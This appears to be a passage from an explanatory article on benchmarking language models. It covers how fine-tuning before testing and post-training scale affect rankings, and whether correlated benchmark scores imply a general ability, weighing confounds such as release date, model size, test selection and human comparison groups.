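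Benchmarks ranked models much more similarly after this practice. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there were no ties, two benchmarks put 88% of pairs of models in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

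Zhang and colleagues also found that perplexity was a poor guide to benchmark scores across model families without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, models with lower perplexity generally scored better. For base models, even the perplexity measured before fine-tuning predicted the scores afterwards. This suggests that the original models already differed in what they could learn, and that unequal practice before fine-tuning had hidden the difference.

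The table of scores also became nearly rank one, with the first principal component accounting for 86% of the variance across all models and 93% within one family. Some of the other dimensions that researchers find in ordinary benchmark scores may therefore come from differences in how much practice models had on the tasks. But the wide range of model sizes also makes a single dimension look stronger. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks with anomalies, such as one where more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning.

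Their method measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can do a task after a fixed amount of practice. This helps a company choose a model to fine-tune for its own work. Someone who uses a released model as it is gets only the ability its developer has already trained into it. If one model improves from 60% to 70% with practice and another improves from 50% to 75%, the second has more potential, but the first is better for that user. Unequal practice may also be one reason why loss on web pages poorly predicted the ranking of Patel and colleagues' finished reasoning models.

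### When post-training supplies most of the ability

The practice in that experiment was short compared with pretraining. Developers now use up to hundreds of billions of tokens for post-training. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested how much pretraining still matters at that scale. They fine-tuned models on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions to math or programming problems. Some models had the full pretraining of Qwen2.5, on 18 trillion tokens. Others had only 10 billion tokens of pretraining or started with random parameters.

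| Pretraining text | Competition math, 7B | Competition math, 14B | Programming, 7B | Programming, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 29% | 44% | 51% |
| 10 billion tokens | 39% | 42% | 52% | 54% |
| 18 trillion tokens | 48% | 45% | 59% | 60% |

Models with no pretraining solved at least about half as many problems as fully pretrained models. With 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the 14-billion-parameter model came within 3 points of the fully pretrained one in math. The loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted would give pretraining losses of about 2.42 for the first of these two models and 1.99 for the second. These estimates are rough because the models were trained on different text from that used to fit the formula, but a gap this large would normally imply a large difference in ability.

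More pretraining still gave better results at both sizes in the table, so pretraining loss mostly predicted the order of the results correctly. But among the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, those pretrained on 10 billion tokens did worse than those with no pretraining. The fully pretrained 7-billion-parameter model also did better at competition math than the 14-billion-parameter one, although the larger model should have had the lower pretraining loss.

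Hassid and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly fits models to the kinds of problems developers will test them on. This is plausible for their experiment, but post-training datasets often contain solutions generated by other pretrained models, so a model that starts from random parameters can still benefit indirectly from pretraining. Competition problems also require little knowledge of the world, so pretrained models would probably have a larger advantage on a test of history or medicine.

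They used only supervised fine-tuning, and they note that RL would still need pretraining. The skills did not transfer between subjects. Even the fully pretrained models did poorly on programming after fine-tuning on math alone, and on math after fine-tuning on programming.

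## Is the dominant dimension a general ability?

Researchers who analyze tables of benchmark scores nearly always find a first component on which every benchmark has a weight of the same sign. Some of them take this as evidence of general intelligence. They reason that scores on different benchmarks correlate positively, so one component accounts for most of the variation between models. They conclude that a single underlying ability produces the scores, and that models differ mainly in how much of it they have.

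Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, confirmed the correlations on 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

Getting from positive correlations to a large first component takes only arithmetic. If p standardized tests have an average correlation of r, a plain average of the scores captures this share of their variance:

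[1 + (p − 1)r]/p

When 12 tests have an average rank correlation of 0.79, the first component captures at least 81% of the variance in their ranks. Zhu measured 79%, slightly less because the component was computed from the scores rather than their ranks. A large first component summarizes the correlations without explaining them, so it isn't extra evidence for a general ability.

### Models from different years

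A wide range of release dates raises the correlations between benchmarks and can create a dominant component on its own. Suppose four models come out in each of three years, and all twelve take a law test and a programming test. Each cell gives a model's law score, then its programming score.

| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20, 20 | 20, 30 | 30, 20 | 30, 30 |
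| 2024 | 50, 50 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 | 60, 60 |
| 2026 | 80, 80 | 80, 90 | 90, 80 | 90, 90 |

Within any one year, the models' law and programming scores are uncorrelated, and the first component accounts for half of the variance, the least possible with two tests. Across all 12 models, the correlation is 0.96 and the first component accounts for 98% of the variance. Developers improved both abilities by 30 points per generation, perhaps for unrelated reasons, and this alone produced the dominant component.

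A real sample that runs from GPT-3.5 to the present has the same problem. Epoch AI thinks this problem helps explain some of the high correlations in its own data, including those for FrontierMath and for METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, on which current models do differ.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured how much of the first component comes from the trend over time. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 have scores on all five main benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond). For these 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis using only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell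 from 0.82 to 0.71. All ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, so models that were unusually good at one test for their release date tended to be unusually good at the others.

Zhu made the same adjustment with newer models. In July 2026, the leaderboard had 421 usable configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting, and 96 of these had scores on all 12 benchmarks. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the tests share before the adjustment for release date and 59.6% after it. This drop is very uncertain because there are so few configurations. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

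Even before the adjustment, the first factor's share is unstable. It rose from 74.5% to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89, and the drop after the adjustment grew to 24 points. Removing a few near-duplicates thus changed the result more than the adjustment had.

Removing the time trend can also remove too much. If models had a general ability that grew every year, the adjustment would subtract that growth along with everything else that changed. The adjusted share measures only how strongly scores correlate among models released at about the same time. Zhu therefore recommends comparing models within one release window, since a buyer usually chooses among models on sale at the same time.

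Benchmark scores are still correlated among recent models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between coding scores on SWE-bench Verified and science scores on GPQA Diamond for 34 leading models from ten developers. But these models came out over 21 months, and their coding scores ranged from about 17% to 81%, so progress over time could still explain much of the correlation. Predicting a model's science score from its coding score also leaves a 95% interval of about 16 points either way. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but differed by up to 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond.

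### Large and small models

Size can create a dominant component in the same way, and it varies widely among open models. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) use Open LLM Leaderboard data to compare scores on the MATH benchmark with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. The two correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to size, because larger models do better on both tests.

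No single score can represent both tests well for those 188 models. If two standardized scores correlate at r, a weighted average with positive weights can correlate with both at no more than √((1 + r)/2). Here r = −0.64, so the limit is 0.42. The results on these two tests are evidence for a general ability in the full leaderboard, but against one in this smaller group.

Kearns tried to separate size from ability more directly, using 4,395 models from the same leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. For each task, Kearns fitted a logistic curve of score against the logarithm of the number of parameters. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Subtracting these curves lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and made the correlations for a few pairs slightly negative. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.48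 among 19 tasks still implies a first component that explains at least 51% of the variance.

Kearns then compared two ways of modeling the capabilities behind the scores. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns's own method, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence the capabilities and applies a logit transformation to the scores after correcting them for guessing. With this method, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor reported by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a stand-in for size.

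The results don't fully support this. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores and no information about size, and its three main factors held 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance. The transformation had therefore removed the dominant factor without any adjustment for size. The factors in the structured model also still correlate with size. In Zhu's data, by contrast, a logit transformation raised the first factor's share to 92%. How much variance a "general factor" holds can depend on technical choices unrelated to intelligence.

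The two approaches can also be compared by how well they predict scores. Kearns held out one task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the remaining models' scores on the held-out task to predict those of the best fifth. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components like those in Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws, and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model predicted better than the components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task about people's schedules. Both sets of capability estimates predicted scores much better than size did, but this test can't show which way of estimating capabilities is better.

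### Did the general factor peak in 2023?

The title of Krakauer's work refers to a trend over time. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component separately for each, using the four benchmarks with the most complete data.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
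| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first followed the same recipe of bigger models and more text, which improved every skill together, and then specialized, with reasoning models, tools and training for code. This is plausible, but the rise is based on three models and the latest fall on four. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test, and no second component was significant in any group large enough to test.

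The remaining fall, between the two middle periods, was from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period. Krakauer considers it real because models within a period came out only months apart. But models released in the same months can differ greatly in strength. Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4 are both in the first of these periods, and they score 0 and 58 on Krakauer's 0-to-100 scale for the first component. If the later models were closer together in overall strength, the share would have fallen even without specialization.

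Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills by subtracting the first component and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were then negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialization that the general factor had hidden, but most of it is an arithmetic result of the subtraction. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. For five tests with equal variance, this makes the average correlation about −1/4, close to Krakauer's figure. Only the pattern of the correlations could be informative about the models. MATH and GPQA Diamond stayed positively correlated, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests a difference between hard reasoning and more routine problem solving.

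### Too weak to count as a factor, strong enough to predict

Zhu tested whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure something that academic benchmarks do not. The study's four economic benchmarks cover professional tasks, work in a computer terminal, customer service with tools, and banking procedures. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and applied two tests, which produced opposite results.

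The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. They did not, since parallel analysis supported only one factor for all 12 benchmarks. But this test is hard to pass when one factor dominates. The 12 standardized benchmarks have a total variance of 12 units, and the first component accounted for 9.5 of them. To pass, a second component had to account for more than 1.57 of the remaining 2.5 units, or nearly two thirds, and it accounted for 0.91.

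To test whether several numbers per model predict a benchmark better than one, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A model's average score explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, and it appeared on the four economic benchmarks together and on three of them individually. The differences between models that a single index misses are apparently too small to count as a factor but large enough to improve predictions.

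This doesn't show that economic ability is a separate ability. The three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by slightly more on average. Zhu also kept the other economic benchmarks among the predictors, so did not test whether academic scores alone would predict economic performance well enough. The advantage also depends on the method. It appeared with the linear methods that fitted best but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

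### Which tests go into the table

The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. The ADeLe Team, who developed another way to profile AI systems, object that factor analysis finds only abilities on which the tested models differ. Nearly all current chatbots write grammatical English, so grammar will not appear as a factor among them, although much older models lacked it. Nor will an ability that nearly every model lacks. Psychologists can rely on a fairly stable human population and on tests that took decades to diversify, while AI researchers analyze a new population every year with whatever benchmarks are popular. The ADeLe Team think this is why results conflict, with Burnell and colleagues finding three factors and Ilić finding one.

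They add that models can't both have only one to three abilities and be jagged, meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look easier. But both can be true of the same data. Suppose every model scores 40 points lower on visual puzzles than on exams. Factor analysis subtracts each test's average, which removes this gap, and the models may still differ along one dimension. Factor analysis describes how models differ from each other, so we can learn little from it about how many abilities each one has.

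Adding tests also does not always add breadth. Sha and Zhao measure breadth by the effective dimensionality, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each component's share of the variance. Two components with half of the variance each give 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.2. The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard have an effective dimensionality of 1.7. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, are nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.96.

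The figure also depends on how finely one divides a test. For MMLU-Pro, it is 1.1 when Sha and Zhao compare models' average scores in 14 subjects, but 6.8 when they compare answers to individual questions. Answers to individual questions are very noisy, which inflates the second figure, and Sha and Zhao treat 6.8 as an upper limit. But averaging can also hide real differences, and most of the tables in which researchers have found a general factor contain only averages.

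### Tests that most benchmarks leave out

The 2026 study *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance on widely used benchmarks. It interprets this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which measure much the same thing. The study therefore gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the model must complete a pattern. In a test of spatial working memory, it must find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening a box unnecessarily. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, it must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning.

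The models did better when the tests were in text than when they were in images. For example, adding a text description to the picture raised GPT-5's score on one version of the box test from 0.63 to 0.99. People showed no such gap in the box test, and in Raven's matrices they found the images easier than the text. People who took the box test without a record of their moves had trouble remembering them, while the models had the full record and still made mistakes in using it.

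However, a model's mean score on the three new tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks, which weakens the claim that standard benchmarks leave out distinct abilities. The best evidence for that claim is the image version of Raven's matrices, where scores correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. But with ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation is about −0.57 to 0.68. The low correlation might also reflect how well models read images more than how well they reason about patterns.

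### Putting people in the same table

Including people among the test-takers can change the number of dimensions needed to explain the scores. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale can't account for this pattern, because whoever ranked higher on it would do better on both tests.

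A Bayesian extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index scores models on four axes instead of one and adds nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best models of summer 2026 score above every human group on the science axis, but on the puzzle axis they are probably above average people and below experts. Four axes also predicted held-out scores much better than one did, though part of this advantage may come from the human scores.

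The evidence for these particular axes is weaker than the evidence that more than one is needed. Only 6% of the cells in the table contain a score, and repeated fits at first found different sets of axes. The fits agreed only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and that each new release in a line of models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of ten fits placed the human groups differently. The axis for older tests provides almost no information about the best current models, because nobody has given them those tests.

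### One cause or many overlapping processes

Psychologists have had this dispute about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Spearman proposed that a general intelligence, g, causes the correlations. As Krakauer recounts, the pattern has held up very well. Separately designed sets of tests give g scores that correlate above 0.95, and these scores predict school results, job performance and health. Psychologists still dispute whether g is a real thing in the mind or only a useful summary.

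Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without a general ability. Suppose a mind, or a language model, has 100 independent skills, and each test draws equally on 60 of them. Two randomly chosen tests then share 36 skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. By the formula at the start of this section, the first component of 12 such tests explains at least 63% of the variance, even though the skills are independent. Tests that each draw on only 20 skills would correlate at about 0.2. Other psychologists propose that abilities start out separate but help each other grow, which also makes them correlate.

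Someone who accepts Thomson's account can still use the first component to make predictions. Zhu's average score explained 77% of the variation in benchmarks left out of the average, and BenchPress recovers hidden scores from a few numbers per model. The common dimension may also be stronger than ordinary scores suggest, since it accounted for 86% of the variance after every model had been trained for each test. Developers can forecast the next model's scores without knowing what causes the correlations, as long as the correlations persist.

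The reason scores rise together matters when a developer changes how models are trained. If all scores depend on one ability, a change that improves that ability should raise every score. But the scores may instead depend on many skills that have so far grown together. A new training method could then raise some scores without raising others, and forecasts based on the old correlations would be wrong.

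Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can test by experiment whether a single general ability explains the scores. More compute with the same recipe raises scores on most tasks, but it could do so by improving one ability or many separate skills. Changing the training text is more informative. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained three small models on different collections, and the model that predicted exam answers best was not the best at predicting everyday common sense. The models that Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned on math alone did poorly at programming. Training so heavily on one subject may have overwritten other skills, but if math and programming relied on a single ability, improving it through math should have helped with programming too.
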